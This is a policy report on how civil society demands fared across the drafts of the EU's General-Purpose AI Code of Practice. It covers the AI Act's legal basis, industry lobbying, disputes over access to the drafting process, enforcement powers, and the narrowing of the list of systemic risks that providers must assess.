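# What civil society asked of the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, and what the four texts did with it

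## The Code, its four texts and the groups that made demands

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that place general-purpose AI models on the market in the European Union. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different kinds of task. A company that follows the Code can cite this as evidence that it meets its duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, in three public drafts and a final text.

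During the drafting, groups working on AI safety, human rights and consumer protection asked for specific commitments. They wanted people outside the companies to test models before release, and researchers to have access to the models afterwards. They also wanted companies to report serious incidents, publish their safety reports and protect employee whistleblowers. Finally, they asked for a broad list of risks that companies must assess.

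### What the AI Act fixes and what it leaves open

The Act addresses *providers*, the companies that place a model on the EU market. Article 53 applies to nearly all of them. A provider must keep technical documentation on its model, give the businesses that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model belongs to the class described next.

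That class is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not belong in the class. Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents "without undue delay", and keep the model secure against theft and attack.

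Few companies fall under Article 55, so the part of the Code that safety and rights groups cared about most was always for a handful of firms. The experts who led the drafting, known as the Chairs, put the number at 5 to 15 in the statement that opens the final safety text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They also warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to adjust it.

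Article 55 is short. It does not mention outside testers, researchers or published reports, and it sets no number of days for reporting an incident. The legislators left that detail to Article 56, which requires the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. Technical standards ordinarily supply the detail in EU product law, but they take a long time to write. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* predicts none before August 2027, two years after the duties began, and describes the Code as the tool for the interim. Article 56 also allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if no adequate code existed by August 2025.

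This arrangement shaped every later argument about the demands. A code can spell out how to meet the Act's duties but can't easily add new ones, so anyone who disliked a demand could object that it went beyond the Act. Supporters had to show that an existing duty meant little without the demand. For example, an evaluation proves less when only the company that wants to sell the model has run it. The Chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in their statement.

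### Four texts in eight months

The Chairs and vice-chairs came from outside the Commission and led four working groups. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests at stake, according to the third draft's opening as given in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Text | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Goals, measures and sub-measures, with open questions to readers |
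| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Objectives, commitments and measures, with first examples of key performance indicators (KPIs) |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 2 commitments for all providers and 16 on systemic risk; no KPIs |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three separate chapters: Transparency, Copyright, Safety and Security |

The first draft set out measures alongside unsettled questions on which the Chairs wanted help, so a demand missing from it had not necessarily been rejected. Five weeks later, the second draft organised the material into commitments, each with measures under it. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) described the KPIs as "preliminary examples" and scheduled the next draft for the week of 17 February. That draft came in March. The final text was due by 2 May under the Act but came in July, three weeks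 before the duties took effect.

The third draft, published in March 2025, removed the key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measurable tests of whether a company has kept a commitment. Article 56 of the Act says codes should contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate", and the words "as appropriate" left the Chairs free to omit them. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described "a more streamlined structure with refined commitments and measures" but did not mention that the KPIs had gone. Their removal matters more in a voluntary code than it might elsewhere, because a regulator now has to judge whether a company has kept its word using terms like "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". The same draft did, however, make the duties to report to the AI Office more exact.

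The final text split the Code into chapters that a company can sign separately. The safety chapter has ten commitments, down from sixteen in the third draft. The drafters merged some commitments and moved the substance of others into measures and appendices, so the lower count is a poor guide to what companies have to do. Finding out whether a promise survived requires looking for its wording throughout the final text.

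### What a signature does

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. They had done so by 1 August 2025.

The Code is not law. A provider that signs can rely on it to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55, and a provider that does not sign has to do so by other adequate means. In its invitation to sign, the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and said this would be more predictable and less work for them. Some commentary, such as the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, goes further and refers to a "presumption of compliance", but the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised European standards, so a provider that relies on the Code still has to demonstrate that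 it complies.

The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not simply for breaking the Code. It takes commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a signatory can leave at any time. The AI Office is to review the text at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated version.

If the drafters dropped a promise that civil society had asked for, Article 55 still applies in full. The AI Office could still conclude that a company that skipped the step had assessed its risks badly, but it would have to argue this from the article's four general duties rather than from a specific promise the company had signed.

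### Signatories and enforcement

On 1 August 2025 the Commission named the first 26 signatories, which included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM (Kroet 2025, Euronews). xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta had refused on 18 July. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Google signed, but wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe.

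By September 2026 the list on the European Commission's page had shrunk to 21 full signatories, plus xAI for its one chapter. The page gives no reason. The large developers have stayed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are all there. Meta is still missing. (Meta did accept a European code in summer 2026, as De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported, but that was a different one, on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations have signed it, and the two are easy to mix up.)

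The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For the first year the Commission could not enforce the duties, and the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers gave it information and discussed their practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI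 models under the microscope* (2026). The same article notes that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

The AI Office used its investigatory powers within the month. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on the 26th, so the earlier date looks right. The Commission later confirmed that more than thirty companies had received them. Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Others, according to Mondaq, covered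 safety and security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Two of those topics had been on the groups' list from the start.

How far the AI Office can press such questions depends partly on its size. In July 2025 the Chairs endorsed a call for the office's AI safety unit to have 100 people. A year later a Commission official told Soares (2026) that the unit had 38, out of 145 staff in the whole office (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts, which depend on the 2027 EU budget.

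### The groups

Four of the organisations that recur in the Code's history focus on safety, meaning the prevention of large-scale harm from very capable models. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance in Europe and the United States. SaferAI, from France, specialises in risk management and rates AI companies on it. Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank interested in the regulator's capacity. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, became widely known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the training of the largest models. It also runs a website with the texts of the Act and the Code.

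Five other groups work on rights or consumer issues. CDT Europe is the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation from Washington. BEUC is the umbrella body of Europe's national consumer organisations. 5Rights works for children's rights online. WITNESS trains people to document human-rights abuses on video, so it is directly affected when anyone can generate convincing footage. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, advocates AI policy based on fundamental rights and democratic values.

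The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, belongs to both camps. It studies how well model evaluations work and how AI affects the people it is used on.

The two camps wanted much the same procedures. Neither wanted companies to assess their own models unobserved, so groups on both sides supported outside scrutiny, incident reports, whistleblower protection and publication. They differed mainly on what the procedures should be for. The safety groups tend to start from a few catastrophic possibilities and a few companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the small number of providers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, without neglecting biological risks or loss of control because there had been no visible "warning shot". Rights and consumer groups start from harms that people already suffer, such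 as discrimination, manipulation or the exploitation of children, which models well behind the frontier can cause.

The list of risks therefore mattered more to the second camp than to the first, because every procedure in the safety chapter applies to the risks that a provider has to identify. Even the strictest rules on outside testing would do nothing for a children's-rights group if providers did not have to test for harm to children. A group worried about engineered pandemics had less reason to fear that its risk would be left out, and could concentrate on who does the testing and when.

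Both camps have stayed active since the Code came out. In November 2026 The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA asked EU leaders for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their complaint that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The same month, the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs, to represent non-commercial views.

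### Kept, strengthened, softened, dropped

A promise in one text is *kept* if the later text has the same duty under the same conditions, and *strengthened* if the duty becomes more exact or wider. It is *softened* if the verb gets weaker, the scope gets narrower, or an exception appears. It is *dropped* if it is no longer a commitment, even if a trace of it survives in a recital (an introductory paragraph that explains a text's purposes).

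A single verb can determine whether a company has broken the Code. Under the final Safety and Security chapter, for example, signatories "will" carry out a full assessment of systemic risks "at least before placing the model on the market". A company that releases its model first and assesses it afterwards has broken this promise, but it would not have done so if the text said "are encouraged to" instead of "will". The Copyright chapter has a provision of this weaker kind. As the Future of Life Institute explains, companies must have a copyright policy, but the Code only encourages them to publish a summary of it.

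If the text kept "will" but added a clause exempting any model that resembles one already assessed, the duty would stay the same for a company's first model. Whether it covered an upgrade would depend on who decides what counts as a resemblance, and on what evidence. The real text has a mild exception of this kind, which lets signatories avoid repeating parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Requiring a fixed number of weeks between assessment and release would strengthen the duty. If the drafters only recognised the value of early assessment in a recital, with no measure requiring it, they would have dropped the duty.

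The verdicts compare the texts with each other, not with what a group asked for, so a duty can stay unchanged from November 2024 to July 2025 and still fall well short of the demand that prompted it. Removing a KPI counts as softening if its measurable test was dropped too, but not if the same test reappeared in a measure.

A measure's verb also only partly shows what the measure requires. The final chapter's recitals call for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the commitment on who inside a company answers for risk, shows how this might work. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. A regulator who reads the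 Code this way could interpret a soft phrase as requiring more than the company that signed it intended, but would find it harder to get around an explicit exception.

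## How comments reached the drafters, and what industry asked for

Five Chairs and eight vice-chairs, appointed by the Commission in September 2024, wrote the Code. Anyone who wanted to add or remove text had to persuade them. Most ways of doing so were open to every registered participant, but one was open only to the companies that the Code would regulate.

### The rounds of comment

The process began with a consultation that closed in September 2024, before any draft existed, so respondents could only describe the code they wanted. In the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and the other Chairs report 427 submissions.

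Participants then joined a plenary and four working groups. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), which the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory researched with its German counterpart LobbyControl, says that more than 1,000 parties expressed interest and nearly 400 organisations received approval. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives a figure of more than 1,400 stakeholders, so the counts probably mix organisations with individuals. The first working group covered transparency and copyright, the second risk assessment, the third technical safeguards and the fourth governance. Much of what civil society wanted, from outside assessment to whistleblower protection, came under governance.

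A survey on the first draft brought in 354 submissions. When the Chairs published the second draft in December, they admitted that they had mostly had time to clarify the text and add missing detail. Participants had until 15 January to respond, a period that included Christmas and New Year. The Chairs also warned that suggestions they had adopted might later be dropped, and that they might not yet have got to the passages they had left unchanged. An unchanged sentence in the second draft is therefore poor evidence that anyone considered and rejected the objections to it.

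Meetings gave participants little room for detail. They submitted questions beforehand on Slido, an online platform, and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or type comments. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, told Corporate Europe Observatory that emojis were the only way to react to a speaker. Participants could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes fell before they had seen the document under discussion. Voting on questions may work for broad concerns, but it is a bad way to propose replacing "encouraged to" with "will" in one measure, so a group with a precise wording in mind had to rely mainly on the written surveys.

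Model providers had their own workshops with the Chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the reported list of invited companies included fifteen from the United States, nearly half the total. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral AI were on the list. The Chairs also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

Participants sent their last comments, on the third draft, at the end of March 2025. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop and got one only after this draft was out. By then, van der Geest said, the organisers were telling them that only minor changes were possible.

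Outsiders saw no further draft for four months, while the Chairs worked on the text in private. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the Code.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation at the end of June. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a director at the Commission. Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which had its own demands for the Code. Their opinion piece does not specify which companies saw the text, or when. If they are right, this access mattered more than the earlier workshops, because the other participants had no current text to comment on.

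After the Code was published in July 2025, a Member of the European Parliament complained that it seemed to excuse some providers from documenting energy use. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole. On that view, anyone who wanted a particular measure changed had to get it changed before publication. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* records this reply and reports that she opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to clarify its position.

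### The Chairs' explanations of their changes

The second draft contains the best direct evidence of why the text changed. The Chairs placed nineteen boxes headed "Explanation of changes" in its part on systemic risk, each covering one commitment or measure, or a few related ones. In them, the Chairs describe what they changed since the first draft and often what kind of respondent had asked for it. Seven directly concern civil society's demands or what companies must tell the AI Office.

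| Subject of the box | Who asked for what, according to the Chairs | What the Chairs did |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment before release | Providers opposed strict mandates; other stakeholders wanted mandatory testing | Set out the cases in which a company needs it |
| Outside assessment after release | Few respondents objected to the first draft | Explained what a safe harbour for testers might involve |
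| Serious incidents | Respondents wanted to know what counts and how to report it | Added detail; encouraged reports of near misses |
| Whistleblowers | "A variety of stakeholders" wanted the main duties of the EU directive restated | Restated them |
| Notice of a large training run | Providers wanted clear standards for estimating computing power | Pointed to standards where they exist |
| Sending the Model Report to the AI Office | Providers feared a need for approval | Made the report due at release, not before |
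| Publication | Providers called it too burdensome and beyond the Act | Allowed more redaction and shorter documents |

Providers appear as the source of a concern in four of the nineteen boxes. They got much of what they wanted on the timing and publication of Model Reports, and some of what they wanted on outside testing. The Chairs were less receptive to the concern that estimating computing power in advance would be an extra duty. They answered that a company is unlikely to start a training run without an estimate because training runs are so expensive.

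None of the boxes credits a change to civil society by name, but that doesn't show that the Chairs listened only to companies. The boxes explain changes, so a group that successfully defended a measure in the first draft would not appear in them. Some boxes also identify commenters only vaguely. For example, "some respondents" persuaded the Chairs to drop a rule that the Model Report must match the documents a company uses for its own decisions, by arguing that legal departments might start requiring approval before staff could research systemic risks. That sounds like a company's complaint, but the Chairs do not say who made it.

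Even so, the boxes can correct a wrong guess about why the text changed. The first draft mentioned near misses in one of its measures, and the second only encouraged companies to report them. In the box, the Chairs say the first draft was inconsistent because the commitment above that measure didn't mention near misses. Without this explanation, a reader might suspect lobbying. The inconsistency explains why the Chairs revisited the passage, but not why they chose to encourage reporting rather than require it.

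The Chairs give no names or numbers, so a box may reflect three submissions or two hundred. They also don't distinguish points made in the survey from points companies made in workshops. They needed their readers' cooperation, so they had reason to show each side that commenting had been worthwhile. The boxes cover only the step from the first draft to the second, so they cannot explain the removal of the KPIs in March or anything that happened between March and July.

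### Industry's case

The companies mainly argued that the Code added duties to those in the Act. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called it "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft argued in papers to member states that the requirements went beyond the Act and would harm innovation, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained these papers.

The strength of the argument depends on the measure. A rule on who should assess systemic risks can be read as explaining the duty to assess them. The Chairs defended their conditions for outside testing this way, citing Recital 114 of the Act. A measure on publication is harder to defend because Article 55 does not mention publication.

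Providers also feared that the Code would create an approval regime in practice, although Article 55 does not require the AI Office's consent to release a model. A company that had to submit its report weeks before release, or wait for an outside assessor to finish, might not dare to release its model until it had heard back. In the second draft, the Chairs tried to calm this fear by asking for the report only at the time of release and by making clear that a company could disagree with its assessors, as long as it recorded the disagreement.

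That answer has a drawback, which the Chairs did not discuss in the boxes. The later the report arrives, the less the AI Office can do before the public is using the model, so avoiding the appearance of an approval step also removes much of the chance to intervene in time.

Providers also objected that the field of evaluation was too young for strict mandates. Few organisations can test whether the most capable models would help someone make biological weapons, for example. The Chairs accepted much of this argument. Under the second draft, a company that searches in good faith and finds no qualified assessor may rely on its own staff, if it gives its reasons. This is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also weakens the incentive for the field to grow, because evaluators can't easily hire and train people for work that no company has to commission.

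Providers also described outside assessment as potentially "unnecessary and onerous" and the publication of Model Reports as overly burdensome. In some of the second draft's KPIs, the Chairs had suggested large commitments of staff time. Under one, larger companies would spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work. Another concerned elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do so that a test does not underestimate it. For the highest level of risk, the suggested target was 75% of the engineering hours the company gave to its largest non-safety project. The Chairs dropped these targets, along with the other KPIs, in the third draft.

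Companies fought harder over copyright than over safety. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had pushed back against outside evaluation, but much more strongly on copyright. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

By the end, the legal argument had largely prevailed, at least in how officials presented the Code. In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". *EU releases final version of AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the trade body techUK, noted that the July text was meant to address the complaint that the rules went beyond the Act. The law firm Paul, Weiss' briefing *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes a description of the Code as guidance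 on existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens".

Unlike other participants, the companies could also refuse to sign the Code. Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies backed it, which let providers use their signatures to dilute the text. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without these signatures. Campaign groups had no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but others stayed because they feared that their absence would weaken the text further.

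### The dispute over access

In findings published on 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process and had used them to weaken the Code. Their evidence came from lobby papers and interviews with participants, some of whom wanted to remain anonymous. In addition to describing the separate workshops, they reported that the organisers had promised to share the minutes but, according to their sources, never did. Groups that did not attend the workshops could not find out what companies had objected to, so they could not respond.

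Many groups had only one or two people to follow the entire process, which widened the gap. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure" and repeated its criticism publicly in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

Google complained of the opposite imbalance. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, it said that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. By headcount it had a point, since roughly 350 of the nearly 400 organisations had no place in the provider workshops. But being able to explain a problem directly to a Chair is an advantage that greater numbers don't cancel. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, who was less critical than most, said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

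The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring", and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Chairs' account of the process. Their second draft lists provider workshops among its main features, next to the surveys and working groups, but lists no equivalent for anyone else. There may have been good reasons to talk to companies separately. For instance, only they know what their testing costs or what they can disclose without helping a thief. But such reasons would justify unequal access, which Regnier denied existed.

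The two campaign groups also complained about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process: the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments before the drafters used them. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, CEPS's paying corporate members included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

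In June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported their argument that the Commission should reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) also reported their claim that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no example of a comment that the consultants left out or distorted, so the complaint identifies a risk at a sensitive stage in the process but does not establish that this happened.

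### Why a match does not prove influence

If a group asked for outside testing in November and the December draft included it, the group's request may have been the reason, but the Chairs could also have got the idea elsewhere. They could have found it in the Act, as they did when they relied on Recital 114. They could have taken it from the companies, some of which already published model cards or system cards (documents that describe a model and its tests) and had signed international safety commitments. Or they may already have supported it. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, had been warning publicly about advanced AI since 2023 and is unlikely to have needed persuading that such models require testing.

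The same caution applies to industry's successes, including the most striking one. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move from the mandatory list of risks to the optional one, and the third draft moved it. Corporate Europe Observatory presents this as the companies getting their way, but the identical wording shows only that they shared a text, not that the Chairs acted on it.

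Other pressures also favoured the change. The Act limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and it is arguable whether discrimination qualifies, since much weaker systems discriminate too. In the second draft, the AI Office had already suggested that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines. The Commission had meanwhile turned towards deregulation, with encouragement from Washington. Lobbying probably helped, since the change closely matched the request, but it's impossible to say whether the Chairs would have made it without lobbying.

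Evidence of influence on the Code is usually weaker for civil society than for industry. The Chairs named providers in some of their explanations, and leaked papers show what Google and Microsoft wanted. A campaign group that claims credit for a sentence in the Code can often point only to its resemblance to the group's own submission.

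## Which risks providers must assess

Most duties in the safety part of the Code attach to a list of risks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final safety chapter, lay down four steps. A provider identifies the systemic risks that its model poses, analyses each of them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis includes testing the model and monitoring it after release. If a provider never identifies a risk, the later steps don't apply to it. (Incident reporting depends less on the list, because the Act itself defines a serious incident and includes breaches of fundamental-rights law.)

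The list changed more between November 2024 and July 2025 than the short descriptions of the Code suggest.

### The list in the four texts

The first draft listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic. Four were cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous models, the use of models to automate AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other two were closer to the concerns of rights groups: large-scale persuasion and manipulation (including disinformation and election interference) and large-scale illegal discrimination.

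Beyond these six, signatories "may identify" further risks. The examples included surveillance, large-scale breaches of privacy, and harm to fundamental rights or the environment. The Chairs had not decided how the list should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, so they asked readers.

| Text | Risks that every provider must assess | Other risks |
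|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | The provider may add them |
| Second draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; "loss of human oversight"; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | A separate list of additional risks to consider |
| Third draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The provider must add them if they meet two conditions |
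| Final text | The same four | The provider must list and analyse them, then decide which are systemic |

The second draft separated "selected" risks from additional ones and kept discrimination among the selected risks. The Chairs also changed "loss of control" to "loss of human oversight", but commenters found the old name clearer, and it returned in March.

The third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, cut the selected risks to four. Providers still had to assess automated AI research, as part of loss of control, but no longer had to assess large-scale discrimination as a risk in its own right. However, the Chairs counted "discriminatory bias" among the model tendencies that can give rise to a systemic risk, and they put the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics under manipulation.

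The definition of manipulation also narrowed. In the first draft it included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". The third draft covers the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, particularly over several turns of conversation, in a way that causes significant large-scale harm. The Chairs put false content and risks to democratic processes in a new Appendix 1.2, whose title describes its contents as risks "for potential consideration". The appendix also covers privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the environment, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

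For each of the four selected risks, a provider had to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one it would consider unacceptable, and make its best efforts to quantify the risk. For the risks in the appendix, tiers were optional, because commenters had told the Chairs that tiers would not suit every kind of risk.

The third draft imposed a conditional duty to select the appendix risks, so it is slightly too simple to call them "optional" or "voluntary", as critics did. Under Measure II.3.1, signatories "shall" also select another systemic risk if they can reasonably foresee that their model will pose it and if it is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the provider judged whether those conditions held, and the Chairs themselves wrote of risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which would have put little pressure on a company to look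 hard for them.

The final text kept the four risks and replaced the loose instruction to consider others with a procedure. Measure 2.1 requires a provider to list the risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. The provider starts from the broad types in Appendix 1.1, which follow the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must take into account what it knows about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information that the AI Office or its Scientific Panel of independent experts has published or sent to it. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. Any risk it judges systemic needs scenarios and a full analysis, as the four do.

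This duty is stronger than in both the first and third drafts. A provider must consider whether any risks to rights are systemic, though it can still conclude that none are. The AI Office can also influence the result, because a signatory that ignored evidence the office had sent it would be breaking the Code. For discrimination, though, the final text remains weaker than the first two drafts, which didn't leave providers to decide whether the risk was systemic.

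### The joint letter

CDT Europe published its analysis a week after the third draft appeared, and other groups followed. CAIDP called the downgrading of rights risks "unacceptable" and argued that it contradicted Article 56(4) of the Act, which deals with the objectives of codes and the interests of affected people. BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) concentrated on transparency and the list of risks. BEUC accepted that the Act limits what a code can do but thought the law had left "ample margin" to protect consumers better.

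After 25 March 2025, sixteen organisations and individuals wrote jointly to Executive Vice-President Virkkunen in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories included 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, Avaaz, CDT Europe, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Writers' Council. They asked her to ensure that the Code included child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and risks to fundamental rights "in the list of types of systemic risk".

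They objected first that the third draft had replaced an investigation based on common principles with a selection of risks that each company made for itself. They also expected this to affect other parts of the Code. Outside assessors would look only at the risks the provider had selected, and a provider could decline to tell downstream companies about a risk it had never assessed.

The letter's word "downgrading" fits some of these risks better than others. Discrimination had been mandatory and lost that status. Child sexual abuse material had never had a settled place on the first draft's mandatory list, so the signatories were asking to raise its status. The third draft therefore took away less than the letter implies, though this doesn't weaken the case for including that risk.

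Two of the safety groups, The Future Society and Pour Demain, also signed, so the dispute over the narrower list was not simply between safety groups and rights groups. Safety groups had little to lose from the change, but they had an interest in a Code that made companies look for risks nobody had listed yet. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute did not sign, but this is weak evidence of their views, since groups decline to sign letters for many reasons.

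METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, used the third draft to write a sample policy for an imaginary developer. The policy, *Safety and Security Framework*, covers the same four risks, so they were at least concrete enough to build a policy around. METR said the document was not its view of an ideal framework.

Some critics wanted a longer list, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, objected to some of the risks that had stayed on it. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it described two of the third draft's categories as among "the most problematic" and worried about their effect on smaller developers.

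The letter's signatories did not get what they asked for. The final text made providers consider rights risks, but it did not add any of them to the four risks that every provider must assess. It is unclear whether the letter led to the requirement to consider them. The Act's negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had sent Virkkunen a similar protest in March, and they may have had more influence.

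### Do rights risks count as systemic?

The Chairs gave two reasons for the shorter list. They wanted to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and they thought the others, though serious, were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". A related argument was that harm to rights mostly arises downstream, when another company builds a product on the model and someone uses it. For example, a biased hiring tool harms applicants when an employer uses it to screen them.

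Both reasons have to fit the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the Act. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies that build on a model.

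This definition weakens the downstream argument. A risk that can spread across the value chain by nature shows up downstream, so it can't be excluded because the harm happens there. Cyberattacks and manipulation also reach their victims through finished products, and the Chairs kept both on the list. The Ada Lovelace Institute's director, Gaia Marcus, compared models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying every vehicle that contains one.

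The argument that other laws cover these risks is partly right, but CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) found a gap in each of them:

- The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply only to high-risk uses, so a product built on a very capable model may escape them. Even a high-risk system's provider only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information. It usually can't retrain the model underneath.
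- The General Data Protection Regulation may apply to a model trained on personal data, but data protection authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and therefore outside the law.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
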